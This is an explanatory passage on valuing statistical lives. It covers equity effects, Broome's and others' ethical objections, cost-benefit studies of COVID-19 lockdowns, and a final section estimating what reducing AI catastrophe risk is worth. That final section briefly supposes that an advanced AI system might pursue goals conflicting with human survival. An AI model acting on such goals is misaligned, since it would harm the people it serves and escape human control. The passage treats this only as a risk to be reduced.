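Car safety rules are likely to resemble the first row if manufacturers pass the cost on to buyers. Giving extra weight to benefits to poor people would then make matters worse, because it would justify still more expensive rules. A government grant, such as federal money for a town's safety program, is closer to the last row. If the government valued lives in a poor town at $1 million each, the town would have a harder time qualifying for money that its residents don't have to repay. Residents might prefer cash, but the government may not offer it. They could also lose if the grant replaces spending they value more.

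Rules on air pollution are harder to judge because both their costs and their benefits can be unevenly spread. In one of Sunstein's examples, poor people pay 49% of an $800 million cost and receive 2% of $1 billion in benefits, so they pay $392 million for protection officially worth $20 million. In another, they pay 51% of $100 million and receive 98% of $2 billion in benefits. Even at their own VSL, a tenth of the official one, those benefits are worth $196 million, nearly four times what they pay. The effects of actual rules also vary. A 1979 study cited by Sunstein found that air-pollution controls brought poorer households a net benefit, while controls on car emissions cost every income group more than it gained.

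Workplace rules can fall anywhere in the table. Sunstein gives the example of a rule that protects construction workers at the expense of richer people, and assumes it doesn't lower the workers' pay. But if dangerous jobs pay more because of the danger, making them safer should reduce that extra pay, so the workers would bear part of the cost.

Who pays also matters when setting values for different countries. In low-income countries, where the average yearly income is roughly $2,300, the American VSL would value a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 at about $1,340 per person, more than half of that income. A government that taxed its citizens to buy safety at that rate would leave them far too little for everything else. The case for a lower value is weaker when a rich country pays to cut pollution that harms people in a poorer one, because the money no longer comes from their limited budgets.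 The OECD recommends separate national values by default, but accepts that a single value may suit air pollution, climate change and common policies within the EU.

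## Ethical objections to pricing risks of death

Adjusting the VSL for age or income makes sense only if the amount people would pay to avoid a small risk is a good guide to how bad the resulting deaths are. In *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), the philosopher John Broome argued that this amount is not a good guide, because people who accept a small risk don't know whether it will kill them.

### One death, two prices

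Suppose a project will kill exactly one person in a population of a million, and nobody yet knows whom.

1. Each person faces a risk of 1 in a million. With a VSL of $10 million, each would accept that risk for $10.
2. Together they would accept $10 million. The project brings $50 million in benefits, so it can pay everyone and still leave a surplus.
3. The next day, the victim learns who she is. Money is useless to her once she is dead, so if she has nobody to leave it to, no sum can compensate her. The other 999,999 people now ask for nothing.
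4. The total compensation has become infinite, and the project fails.

The project causes the same death and brings the same benefits on both days, and only people's knowledge has changed. Broome concludes that the $10 million measures the expectations a project creates, not the project itself.

He adds cases in which the ignorance looks easier to exploit. The victims' names might be in a sealed box that the government chooses not to open. Or the government might plan to close the only center that treats a rare disease while its own laboratory holds test results that patients haven't seen. If it closes the center before telling them their results, it can compensate them cheaply. Under the method, a project that kills a thousand unknown people would also rank above one that kills a single known person.

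In another case, people ignore a risk of 1 in 10 million and ask for no compensation for bearing it. The government of a country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and record no cost. A constant VSL solves this problem because, at $10 million per death, the five deaths count as a $50 million cost whether or not anyone worries about the risk.

### Three replies to Broome

The economist Ezra Mishan, whose method Broome attacked, held that each person knows her own interest best, so if she would take $10 for the risk, analysts should accept that figure. Broome answered that people can't fully know their own interest because they don't know the future, and that the person who will die has an interest in refusing every offer.

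That answer would also discredit almost any other choice under uncertainty. A driver who dies in a crash would have been better off at home, but the trip may still have been a reasonable choice. If everyone in the example faces the same risk and receives $50 in benefits, all one million people have good reason to vote for the project. Mishan's reply fails when the government knows the victim's name or could easily find it out, because she would then be agreeing to a lottery after the draw, with the organizer hiding the result.

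Governments also have to choose policies before they know the outcomes. Broome replies that a government knows that someone will die, even if it doesn't know who. This is true of most national policies, but the alternatives usually cause deaths too, so a government can't choose between policies just by knowing that someone will die.

The third reply is that a rule that ignores people's consent beforehand would forbid roads, since building and using them is almost certain to kill someone. Broome agrees that such a ban would be absurd but denies that his argument leads to it. He holds that a project that compensates everyone is an improvement, but that being unable to compensate everyone doesn't show a project is bad. No number of roses could make up for a major loss, but this shows only that roses are a poor measure of large losses, and he thinks the same is true of money. In his view, compensation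 tests can't judge projects that kill people. This avoids a ban on roads, but it leaves a government with no way to decide how much to spend on making them safer.

*Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?* (Linnerooth 1982) gives a better answer to the claim that the VSL measures ignorance. A person who dies loses a finite amount of wellbeing, but the compensation she demands for a large risk overstates that loss because money is of little use to her if she dies (the dead-anyway effect). This effect is tiny for small risks, so asking her in advance works well. If she is certain to die, she demands infinite compensation because money can no longer help her, not because her death has become worse. This largely defeats the claim, at least when the risks are small and similar.

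### When some people face more risk than others

The paradox can arise even if nobody faces certain death. In *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Hammitt and Treich (2007) show this with an example of two people for whom each extra dollar is worth the same amount while they are alive and nothing after they die.

To put numbers on the example, suppose two people each have $100,000 and would be sure to survive without the project. The project gives each of them $12,000 and adds an average risk of death of 10%. If neither knows who is in more danger, each requires $11,111 to accept the risk, and the project passes the cost-benefit test. If they learn that one faces a 20% risk and the other none, the first requires $25,000, which exceeds the project's total benefits of $24,000, so it fails. The expected number of deaths, 0.2, and the pair's average expected wellbeing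 are the same in both cases.

Information about who would be saved can lower the measured benefit of a safety program. A million people might each pay $10, or $10 million in total, to prevent one death among them. If they knew who would be saved, only that person would pay, and she could pay no more than she has. Hammitt and Treich therefore find that cost-benefit analysis does not systematically favor known victims, although the public often seems to. They suggest political reasons for this preference, such as the blame officials face when a named person dies.

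They also warn that anyone with private information about risks could time its release to get the decision they want. Counting expected deaths avoids this problem, because the count is the same whether or not people know who is in danger.

The table shows four ways to spread one expected death over a million people.

| How people die | Chance that anyone dies | Compensation they would accept beforehand |
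|---|---|---|
| One known person dies | 100% | No sum is enough |
| One person dies at random | 100% | $10 million |
| Each person runs a separate risk of 1 in a million | 63% | $10 million |
| Everyone dies together or nobody does | 1 in a million | $10 million |

Broome's complaint is weakest when a risk would kill either everyone or nobody, because there is almost certainly no victim and nobody profits from someone else's bad luck. But the $10 million figure is also least complete in this case, because it adds up what people would accept for risks to their own lives and leaves out the loss of the whole community. On human extinction, Broome (2022) notes in *How to value a person's life* that the species may have a value beyond the wellbeing of its members.

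Consent is a separate problem. If the project's $50 million goes to another city, the million residents bear the risk and receive nothing. They have not agreed to the risk, and the $10 is only what each would have asked for to accept it, had anyone made an offer.

### Compensation that nobody pays

That project could still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the other city could pay the residents $10 million and keep $40 million. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this standard of possible compensation in 1939.

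Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, argues that the winners' ability to compensate the losers doesn't show that a change is good. Suppose the hovel of Lazarus, a poor man, slightly spoils the view from the castle of Dives, a rich man. Dives would pay $50,000 to have it moved to a worse neighborhood, and Lazarus would accept $5,000. Dives could compensate Lazarus with $45,000 to spare, but moving Lazarus without paying him would seriously harm a poor man for the sake of a rich man's view.

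The test can also give contradictory results. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass the test and then reversing it can pass too. He suggested approving a change only if it passes and its reversal fails. In 1955 Terence Gorman showed that this version can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

One defense is that people who lose from one policy will gain from others, so most will come out ahead over time. This works reasonably well for small sums of money spread across many projects, but not for someone who dies in the first project or for a town that always gets the polluting factory.

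The Kaldor–Hicks standard of possible compensation also affects how governments value deaths in other countries. In 2023, EPA estimated the social cost of carbon, the harm done by each additional ton of carbon dioxide, and deaths made up more than half of it. EPA set the value of a death in proportion to national income and used the Kaldor–Hicks standard to defend this choice. As a result, Broome writes, one Swiss life counts for about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives. In 1995, governments of poor countries objected to similar values in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body.

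The EPA can fairly say that its figures describe what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not what their lives are worth. But when it adds those figures together to choose a policy, it treats a dollar as equally important to everyone.

### Adding up wellbeing, with priority for the worse off

The legal scholar Matthew Adler favors comparing people's wellbeing directly. In his approach, called prioritarianism, analysts estimate how well each person's life goes, give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off, and add up the results.

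In the invented example below, a government can lower the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for either a rich person or a poor one, at the same cost to taxpayers. The wellbeing numbers cover a whole life. Taking the square root of each number gives priority to the worse off, because an extra unit raises the square root of a small number more than it raises the square root of a large one.

| | Rich person | Poor person |
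|---|---|---|
| VSL | $20 million | $1 million |
| Willingness to pay for the reduction | $200 | $10 |
| Lifetime wellbeing if she dies this year | 64 | 16 |
| Lifetime wellbeing if she survives | 100 | 49 |
| Gain from surviving | 36 | 33 |
| Gain in the square root | 2 (from 8 to 10) | 3 (from 4 to 7) |

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, protecting the rich person is worth 20 times as much as protecting the poor person. If wellbeing is added up without weights, protecting the rich person is worth only slightly more, by 36 to 33. If the worse off are given priority, protecting the poor person is worth 50% more than protecting the rich person.

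This version also avoids Broome's paradox. It weights each possible outcome and then multiplies by its probability, so a death counts the same whether or not anyone knows who the victim will be.

Giving priority to the worse off can mean rejecting a gamble that everyone wants. Suppose a policy replaces a guaranteed wellbeing of 49 for each person with an equal chance of 100 or 9. Average wellbeing would rise to 54.5, so each person might reasonably accept. But if policies are judged by the average square root of wellbeing, which gives more weight to gains for the worse off, this one would fail because that average would drop from 7 to 6.5. Someone who thinks consent beforehand should settle the matter will find this unacceptable. Analysts also have to decide how much priority to give the worse off, and they can't learn that from studies of wages.

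Broome objects to the most extreme version, which gives weight only to the worst-off person. If two people are in mortal danger and one will be in poor health even if she survives, this version assigns equal value to saving each of them, which may seem fair. But it also assigns equal value to two equally expensive treatments for a single patient when one would leave her healthy and the other would leave her ill. The example is convincing against the extreme version, but the square-root version still ranks the better treatment higher.

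### Broome's later view

Broome wrote in *Reply to Jones-Lee* (2007) that it is not philosophy's job to give governments direct practical advice. By 2022 he was proposing a method they could use. He still rejects adding up the unadjusted amounts people would pay, but he now accepts that these amounts contain useful information.

In Broome's later view, a risk is bad because of what it might cause, so a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is 1/10,000 as bad as death. Exposing 10,000 similar people to that risk is then as bad as exposing one person to certain death. He adds that spreading the risk is fairer, and that governments should consider fairness separately from the total good a policy does. For example, a hospital might do the most good by saving patients who are otherwise healthy, but it would be unfair to refuse treatment to someone because she already has a disability.

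Broome suggests measuring the value of saving a life by adding up the wellbeing in the extra years the person would live. In practice, he would treat a year of healthy life as equally valuable for everyone and use that value to work out how much a dollar matters to each person.

Suppose a rich person would pay $500,000 for a healthy year and a poor person would pay $25,000. With Broome's weights, each of the poor person's dollars counts 20 times as much as the rich person's. A project that gives the rich person a benefit worth $1,000 to her and costs the poor person $100 passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it fails with these weights because the poor person's loss counts as $2,000.

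The weights apply to everything people buy, not just safety, so the method avoids Sunstein's objection that a uniform VSL can push more safety on poor people than they want to pay for.

Treating a healthy year as equally good for everyone is still an approximation. A healthy year may be better for a rich person than for a poor one, although Broome notes that happiness rises much less than in proportion to income. The method also gives less weight to saving people who have few years left, which would revive the dispute over the EPA's "senior discount" unless fairness overrode that lower weight.

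### Whether life should have a price at all

Some people object to putting any price on a life, no matter who sets it or how carefully. Valuing a life on the same scale as cars and electricity seems to treat it as something to buy and sell.

Agencies usually answer that they are pricing small risks, not lives. Broughel calls this semantics in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, because an agency that expects a rule to save two people multiplies the VSL by two. Broome makes a similar point. Agencies use the VSL to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, whatever they call it.

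A better answer is that governments put a price on life even if they refuse to name one. Whenever they turn down a safety measure because it costs too much, they treat the lives it would save as worth less than that cost. Keeping these prices hidden can also lead to deaths that the same money could have prevented. Linnerooth cites a 1980 survey of 57 American programs by John Graham and James Vaupel, in which a workplace limit on the chemical acrylonitrile cost about $11 million per life saved and automatic seat belts cost $88. Moving money from the acrylonitrile limit to seat belts would save far more people, as long as some cars still lacked the belts.

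A government with a fixed safety budget can compare programs by their cost per death avoided, without putting a dollar value on preventing a death. It does need such a value, stated or implied, to decide how large the budget should be, because the money could also pay for schools or stay with taxpayers.

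## Pricing COVID-19 deaths to judge lockdowns

In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and businesses and told people to stay home to slow the spread of COVID-19. A team at Imperial College London had projected up to 2.2 million American deaths if nobody tried to control the virus. Economists used the VSL to judge whether preventing those deaths was worth the lost output. Hammitt notes that at $10 million per death, preventing 100,000 deaths would be worth $1 trillion, nearly 5% of yearly US output.

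### The basic calculation

Most of the studies used some version of this formula:

net benefit = VSL × (deaths without the policy − deaths with it) − (output without the policy − output with it)

In April 2020, Thunström, Newbold and colleagues published one of the first results in *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*. They used a standard epidemic model, which tracks how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered. They assumed that each infected person initially infects 2.4 others and that social distancing cuts contacts by 38%, a figure from research on Australia's response to the 1918 flu. In the model, distancing reduces total infections from 287 million to 188 million and saves 1.24 million lives.

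At $10 million each, the lives saved by distancing are worth $12.4 trillion. Distancing costs $7.21 trillion in lost output over 30 years, which leaves a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion. The policy would break even at a VSL of $5.85 million.

About 60% of the avoided deaths depend on an assumption about hospitals. In the model, the virus kills 0.5% of the people it infects, but 1.5% of those who fall ill once more than 36 million people are infected at the same time. If the death rate stayed at 0.5%, avoiding 99 million infections would save only about 500,000 lives, worth $5 trillion, which is less than the policy's cost.

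### Results from four studies

Greenstone and Nigam (2020) estimated the benefits of three to four months of moderate distancing, but not the costs. *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?* (Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren, 2020) reports that Greenstone and Nigam found distancing would save 1.76 million lives, worth $7.94 trillion. That is about $4.5 million per life, because they used a model in which the VSL falls steeply at older ages.

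Broughel and Kotrous (2021), in *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, estimate that state orders prevented 940,000 to 1.04 million deaths in the first American wave. They subtracted the roughly 161,000 COVID-19 deaths among people aged 15 and over by August 1, 2020, from the 1.1 million to 1.2 million that the Imperial team had projected if only the sick, their households and people at high risk kept away from others.

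They value each death at $338,000, the average amount the victims would still have produced at work and at home. State orders lasted 42 to 65 days on average and cost $5.1 billion a day. After adding savings from less illness and hospital care, they estimate a net benefit of $301 billion to $551 billion.

A British study by David Miles and others (2020) reached the opposite conclusion. It valued each life at £300,000 and found that the lockdown's costs exceeded its benefits by £68 billion to £547 billion, according to *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*. The £300,000 represents ten years of healthy life at £30,000 each, the most the National Health Service usually pays for one. In the case most favorable to the lockdown, which gives the £68 billion loss, it saved 440,000 lives, worth £132 billion, at a cost of £200 billion.

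| Study | Deaths avoided | Value per death | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunström and colleagues, US | 1.24 million | $10 million | $7.21 trillion | Gain of $5.2 trillion |
| Greenstone and Nigam, US | 1.76 million | About $4.5 million | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Broughel and Kotrous, US | 0.94 to 1.04 million | $338,000 | $214 billion to $332 billion | Gain of $301 billion to $551 billion |
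| Miles and others, UK, most favorable case | 440,000 | £300,000 | £200 billion | Loss of £68 billion |

The highest value that the American studies place on each death avoided is about 30 times the lowest, while their highest number of deaths avoided is less than twice the lowest.

The cost estimates also differ because the studies cover different periods. Thunström and colleagues count lost output for 30 years and assume that the economy never fully catches up, while Broughel and Kotrous count only the weeks when state orders were in force. Thunström and colleagues expected output to fall by 6.2% in 2020 with distancing and by 2.0% without it. Broughel and Kotrous put the actual fall at about 3.5%.

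Broughel and Kotrous also try a VSL of $11.3 million, which raises the value of the avoided deaths to between $10.6 trillion and $11.9 trillion. They warn against subtracting their cost estimate from that total, because the VSL reflects everything people would lose by dying, including time with family and friends, while the cost estimate includes only lost output. A fair comparison would also count what people would have paid to avoid months of isolation. Thunström and colleagues' net benefit has the same problem, since it subtracts lost output from a benefit based on willingness to pay.

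The British result depends just as heavily on the price. At roughly £2 million per death, the official British value for road safety, the 440,000 lives would be worth £880 billion, more than four times the £200 billion cost. The health service's £30,000 is a guide to how much health it can buy with a fixed budget, so it is useful for choosing between treatments but does not show how much the public would give up to survive a pandemic. The road value may be too high, because it comes from people who mostly had many more years to live.

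### Adjusting for the victims' age

About 81% of the Americans who died of COVID-19 between February and May 2020 were 65 or older. Robinson and colleagues calculated an average value per death in three ways and applied each to the 1.24 million lives in Thunström and colleagues' study.

| Method | Average value per death | Total benefit | Net benefit after $7.2 trillion in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
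| Same VSL at every age | $10.63 million | $13.2 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| VSL that peaks in middle age | $8.31 million | $10.3 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| Same value for every life-year | $4.47 million | $5.5 trillion | −$1.7 trillion |

Of the three methods, the policy therefore fails only when analysts count life-years. The published version of the study raised the middle figure to $8.5 million, according to The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (2020).

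The $8.31 million figure uses wage data that stop at age 62, so Robinson and colleagues assumed that everyone older, the group most at risk, had the same value as a 62-year-old, $8.15 million. The life-year method values a person over 85 at $2.03 million. A version of the same wage study that doesn't adjust for differences between generations gives an average of $4.18 million. The break-even value of $5.85 million lies between these estimates, so the evidence on age doesn't show whether the policy was worthwhile.

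The life-year figure could be too high. Most victims had other illnesses, but Robinson and colleagues assume victims would otherwise have lived as long as other people their age. Broughel and Kotrous make the same assumption and estimate that the average victim lost 13.8 years. They cite another study that allows for existing illness and puts the loss at the equivalent of 6.1 to 10.2 healthy years.

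The valuation method matters less when the policy is estimated to save very many lives. Using a model by Acemoglu and others, Robinson and colleagues calculate that a uniform lockdown would save 8.7 million American lives at a cost of $2.15 trillion. The benefits easily exceed the cost under all three methods. But 8.7 million is about 2.7% of the population and four times the number of deaths the Imperial team projected for an uncontrolled epidemic, so the result is weak support for a lockdown.

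### A limit on what people can give up

All these studies multiply deaths by a fixed value, even though avoiding a pandemic is a large change in risk. Hall and colleagues instead apply the correction for large risks and estimate how much of one year's consumption society should be willing to give up to avoid all the deaths. Their estimate is 41% if the virus would kill 0.81% of the population, and 28% if it would kill 0.44%, as a later antibody study suggested.

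Working backwards from their formula, with relative risk aversion of 2, shows that simple multiplication would give 69% of a year's consumption for the higher death rate and 39% for the lower one. Adjusting for a limited budget therefore reduces the value by about two-fifths in the first case and a little over a quarter in the second.

Age matters more than the budget in this calculation. In the table, the death rate is 0.44%, which would mean about 1.4 million American deaths, and average consumption is $45,000.

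| Method | Value of avoiding the deaths |
|---|---|
| Ordinary VSL of $10.8 million | $15.6 trillion |
| Lower value for older victims | $5.7 trillion |
| Lower value for older victims and a limited budget | $4.1 trillion |

The last figure, which works out at $2.9 million per death, is well below the $7.2 trillion cost in Thunström and colleagues' study. The two aren't directly comparable, because Hall and colleagues take the whole payment out of one year, while the $7.2 trillion is spread over 30 years.

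### Reasons to doubt the $10 million

Hammitt argues that $10 million per death may be too high for COVID-19 because of the size of the risk, the age of the victims and the fall in people's incomes.

By May 2020, the virus had killed more than 1 in 2,000 people in Italy and Spain and more than 1 in 500 in New York City. The projected 2.2 million American deaths would have been about 7 in 1,000. The risk was much higher for older people. If all the projected deaths had occurred among the 54 million Americans aged 65 and over, their risk would have been about 4 in 100. (Hammitt gives 2 in 100, because he puts their number at 100 million.) Applying the ordinary VSL to that 4 in 100 risk implies that each of them would pay about $400,000 to remove it, which few could afford.

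There is little evidence on how much people would pay to reduce large risks. Hammitt suggests that people may set aside a fixed share of their income for health and safety. Someone who never spends more than 20% of her income on safety would pay far less than the standard model predicts.

But other evidence suggests that people will sacrifice a great deal to survive. In a survey by Shrime and others (2018), people imagined that they had a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of curing them and of leaving them bankrupt. On average, they valued a rise in their chance of being cured five times as much as an equal rise in their chance of avoiding bankruptcy. The largest group, 31% of the sample, cared only about being cured.

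Hammitt finds that theory and surveys disagree about how much age affects the VSL. In models of lifetime spending, the VSL of a 40-year-old is roughly two to twelve times that of a 75-year-old, while in surveys it is only about 1.3 to 2.2 times as high. In a review of 26 surveys, 14 showed a lower value for people over 65, usually by 20% to 35%, and the other 12 showed no difference or a higher value.

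The value of a lockdown also depends on how long the danger would last without it. If a vaccine will soon end the pandemic, a lockdown reduces the risk for only a year or so. If the virus would otherwise remain a threat for decades, younger people gain more from controlling it because they have more years left to live. A permanent reduction in yearly risk could be worth three times as much to a 40-year-old as to a 75-year-old, even if they have the same VSL.

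Hammitt's third reason is weaker. The pandemic lowered many people's incomes, but a temporary loss reduces the VSL much less than a permanent one. Suppose a person expects to live another 40 years after this one and her utility is the square root of her consumption. A 10% fall in her income would lower her VSL by 10% if it were permanent, but by only about 5% if it lasted one year, because her later years would be as good as before. Governments can also borrow to support people's spending during a short recession.

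The VSL for COVID-19 could also be higher because people may pay more to avoid a danger that is new, dreaded, poorly understood and able to kill many people at once. Robinson and colleagues report that such features might as much as double the VSL. Doubling the life-year figure of $4.47 million gives $8.9 million, enough for the policy in Thunström and colleagues' study to pass a cost-benefit test after all. But Hammitt considers the evidence on the size of this effect weak, and the surveys on imposed risks and cancer give no consistent figure either.

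### People who stayed home without orders

All of these results depend on an assumption about what would have happened without a lockdown, and the early studies assumed that people would have carried on almost as usual. An Australian study, *Are We Better-Off?*, warns that comparing a lockdown with doing nothing greatly inflates the benefits, because people change their behavior when they see danger rising.

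Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) measured this change with cell-phone records of visits to more than 2 million American businesses. They compared businesses in the same local area but on opposite sides of a county or state border, where different orders applied. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, but the orders explained only 7 of those points. Visits began to fall before the orders took effect and fell more in counties that reported more deaths. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly.

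On this evidence, early studies overstated both the lives saved and the output lost because of lockdowns, since people would have stayed home anyway. If orders caused only 7/60 of both the benefits and the costs in Thunström and colleagues' study, the net benefit would fall from $5.2 trillion to $0.6 trillion but stay positive.

Benefits and costs need not shrink equally, though. A healthy young person may go out too much because she ignores the danger to people she could infect, so an order that changes her behavior could save many lives for its cost. An order that closes a park or a quiet shop might save almost none. Data on visits to businesses also don't measure how many infections occur at private gatherings or in offices.

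Broughel and Kotrous compare state orders with a scenario in which some people protect themselves, which is more realistic than one in which nobody does. But the scenario assumes a fixed amount of distancing no matter how many people are dying, and the Imperial team published it before American officials advised the general public to wear masks. Broughel and Kotrous acknowledge that if most people would have kept their distance without the orders, their estimates of both the benefits and the costs are too high.

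### What later evidence shows

Deaths after the first wave also complicate the estimate. The American death toll rose from about 161,000 in August 2020 to more than 500,000 by mid-February 2021, after many states had relaxed their rules. In the scenario without orders, nearly all the deaths occur before August. Counting the 340,000 later deaths against the policy, at $338,000 each, would reduce its benefit by about $115 billion. The policy would still have a net gain, unless the later illnesses and restrictions cost much more than the deaths.

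Researchers still disagree about how many lives lockdowns saved. Flaxman and others (2020) estimated that government measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. Their model attributes nearly all of the fall in transmission to those measures, so the estimate includes much of the effect of voluntary changes in behavior.

Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2022) reviewed studies that compared places with stricter and looser rules. They concluded that lockdowns in the spring of 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 0.2% on average. They later revised this estimate to about 3%, or some 4,000 American lives. They defined a lockdown as any compulsory measure, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of a strict stay-at-home order imposed early. Places with rising deaths were also more likely to impose strict rules, which can make the rules look ineffective.

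In 2025, the UK's official COVID-19 Inquiry cited modeling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total. The Inquiry also concluded that a full lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced milder measures sooner.

The value per death determines which of these estimates would justify the American orders. At $11.3 million per death, the orders had to save between 19,000 and 29,000 lives to cover the $214 billion to $332 billion in lost output. At $338,000, they had to save between 630,000 and 980,000, not counting savings from less illness. The revised review's estimate of 4,000 lives is too low at either value. But if the orders changed behavior that little, they probably also cost much less than $214 billion.

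Comparisons between places suggest that saving lives didn't always require sacrificing output. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones (2020), in *Macroeconomic Outcomes and COVID-19*, found that South Korea, Japan, Germany and Norway had relatively few deaths and small economic losses, while New York City, Lombardy, the United Kingdom and Madrid had many deaths and large losses. They attribute the bad results to some mixture of bad luck and policy mistakes. Places where the virus arrived early, for example, often failed to protect nursing homes. A fast, effective response can therefore protect both health and the economy, though such comparisons can't show how much of a country's success came from its policies.

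### Applying one VSL to a whole population

Using a constant VSL can also change which lockdown looks best. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* considers a virus that would kill 0.89% of the population if uncontrolled. It searches for the length and strictness of distancing with the largest net benefit, using either a constant VSL or one that falls as the risk reduction grows.

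| Best distancing policy | Constant VSL | Falling VSL |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 months | 4.6 months |
| Reduction in contacts | 62% | 34% |
| Reduction in deaths | 97% | 23% |
| Value of lives saved, as a share of yearly output | 121% | 25% |
| Cost, as a share of yearly output | 76% | 15% |
| Net benefit, as a share of yearly output | 45% | 10% |

With a constant VSL, the lives saved are worth more than the country's annual output, and the best policy is a strict lockdown for most of the year. With a falling VSL, the best policy is much shorter and milder, and most of the deaths still occur. Distancing passes a cost-benefit test in both cases, so a government that only compared a lockdown with doing nothing would not learn how much the choice of VSL changes the best length and strictness.

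It could also miss better alternatives. In the same model, testing everyone about every other day for ten months and isolating those who test positive has a net benefit of 25% of yearly output with a falling VSL, compared with 10% for distancing. With a constant VSL, the net benefit is 73% for an even more intensive testing program and 45% for distancing. Reliable tests weren't widely available in the spring of 2020, so these results are more useful for preparing for the next epidemic than for judging the first lockdowns.

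*The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* (Viscusi 2023) uses the ordinary VSL for a different purpose, measuring the toll after the fact. COVID-19 had killed about 1.12 million Americans by January 2023. Valued at $11.4 million each, those deaths cost $12.7 trillion, or $38,370 per US resident. The United States had 17% of the world's recorded deaths but 43% of the $29.4 trillion global cost, because Viscusi assigns a lower VSL to countries with lower incomes.

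Viscusi's totals assume many separate policies, each of which lowers people's risk slightly. He does not claim that the government should have spent $12.7 trillion on one policy to prevent all the deaths. The ordinary VSL suits any one of the small policies, such as better ventilation in a city's schools, because each policy costs each person little. But enough of them to prevent every death could cost a family of four up to $153,000 in total, even if each passed its own cost-benefit test. A government that approves such policies one at a time therefore has to lower the VSL as the total cost grows.

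## Estimates of what reducing AI catastrophe risk is worth

Several writers have applied the VSL to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill almost everyone at once. AI might help someone create an extremely lethal virus, or a system more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Nobody knows how likely either outcome is, but we can use the VSL to estimate what making it less likely is worth. The estimates range from a few billion dollars to several trillion a year.

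### From one in a million to $3.3 billion

A short version of the argument circulates online. About 330 million people live in the United States, and agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. If an AI catastrophe would kill every American, lowering its probability by 1 in a million is worth:

330 million × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $3.3 billion

With the current HHS value of $14.1 million, the total would be $4.7 billion. Neither figure includes people in other countries or future generations.

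The multiplication works for a change this small because each American would pay only $10. For a reduction of 1 in 100, the same steps give $33 trillion, which is more than the country produces in a year and equals $100,000 per person. Posner's calculation for the particle collider has the same structure but uses a far lower price per life.

The $3.3 billion is the most that a program should cost if it lowers the risk by 1 in a million. The figure doesn't show that any program can do that, so an analyst who wants to recommend spending also needs a list of measures, their cost and an estimate of their effect.

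### A $400 billion program against three dangers

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give all three for a ten-year American program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. AI alone accounts for about 1.05% per decade. World population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed at least 5 billion people would kill at least five in nine. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years,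 roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

The table adds up their costs.

| Part of the program | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefense | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to detect new pathogens in water | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
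| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion and assume the program lowers the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit in four steps.

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
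3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Americans who are already alive would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion, so the program's benefit would exceed its cost even if it counted only them.

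These inputs are much more cautious than those in the online argument. They make a 1-in-a-million reduction in risk worth $646 million, about a fifth of that argument's $3.3 billion. The difference comes from the lower VSL, the assumption that some people would survive, and the discounting.

The budget correction for large risks also makes little difference here, because at $7 million per death, each American would pay about $3,850 for the whole reduction, less than a tenth of a year's consumption.

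### Where the 0.1 points come from

The cost estimates are based on published budgets, but the reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about. They think the program would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds, which they call a low bar. This reduction is about a twentieth of the 1.85% risk.

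Their best estimate of the reduction is 0.5 points, which puts the benefit at more than five times the cost. Also using the Department of Transportation's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate raises the benefit to $8.05 trillion, which is more than 20 times the cost and over 12 times the cautious figure. The more effective program contributes a factor of 5, the higher VSL about 1.7 and the lower discount rate about 1.5. Most of the increase therefore comes from the program's assumed effectiveness, which is the least certain input because a 0.5-point reduction would remove more than a quarter of the decade's risk.

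They also check the result by valuing life-years. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the cautious benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the benefit would be about $206 billion, less than the cost of the full program. They consider that threshold outdated and believe that many of the individual measures would be worth their cost even at $50,000.

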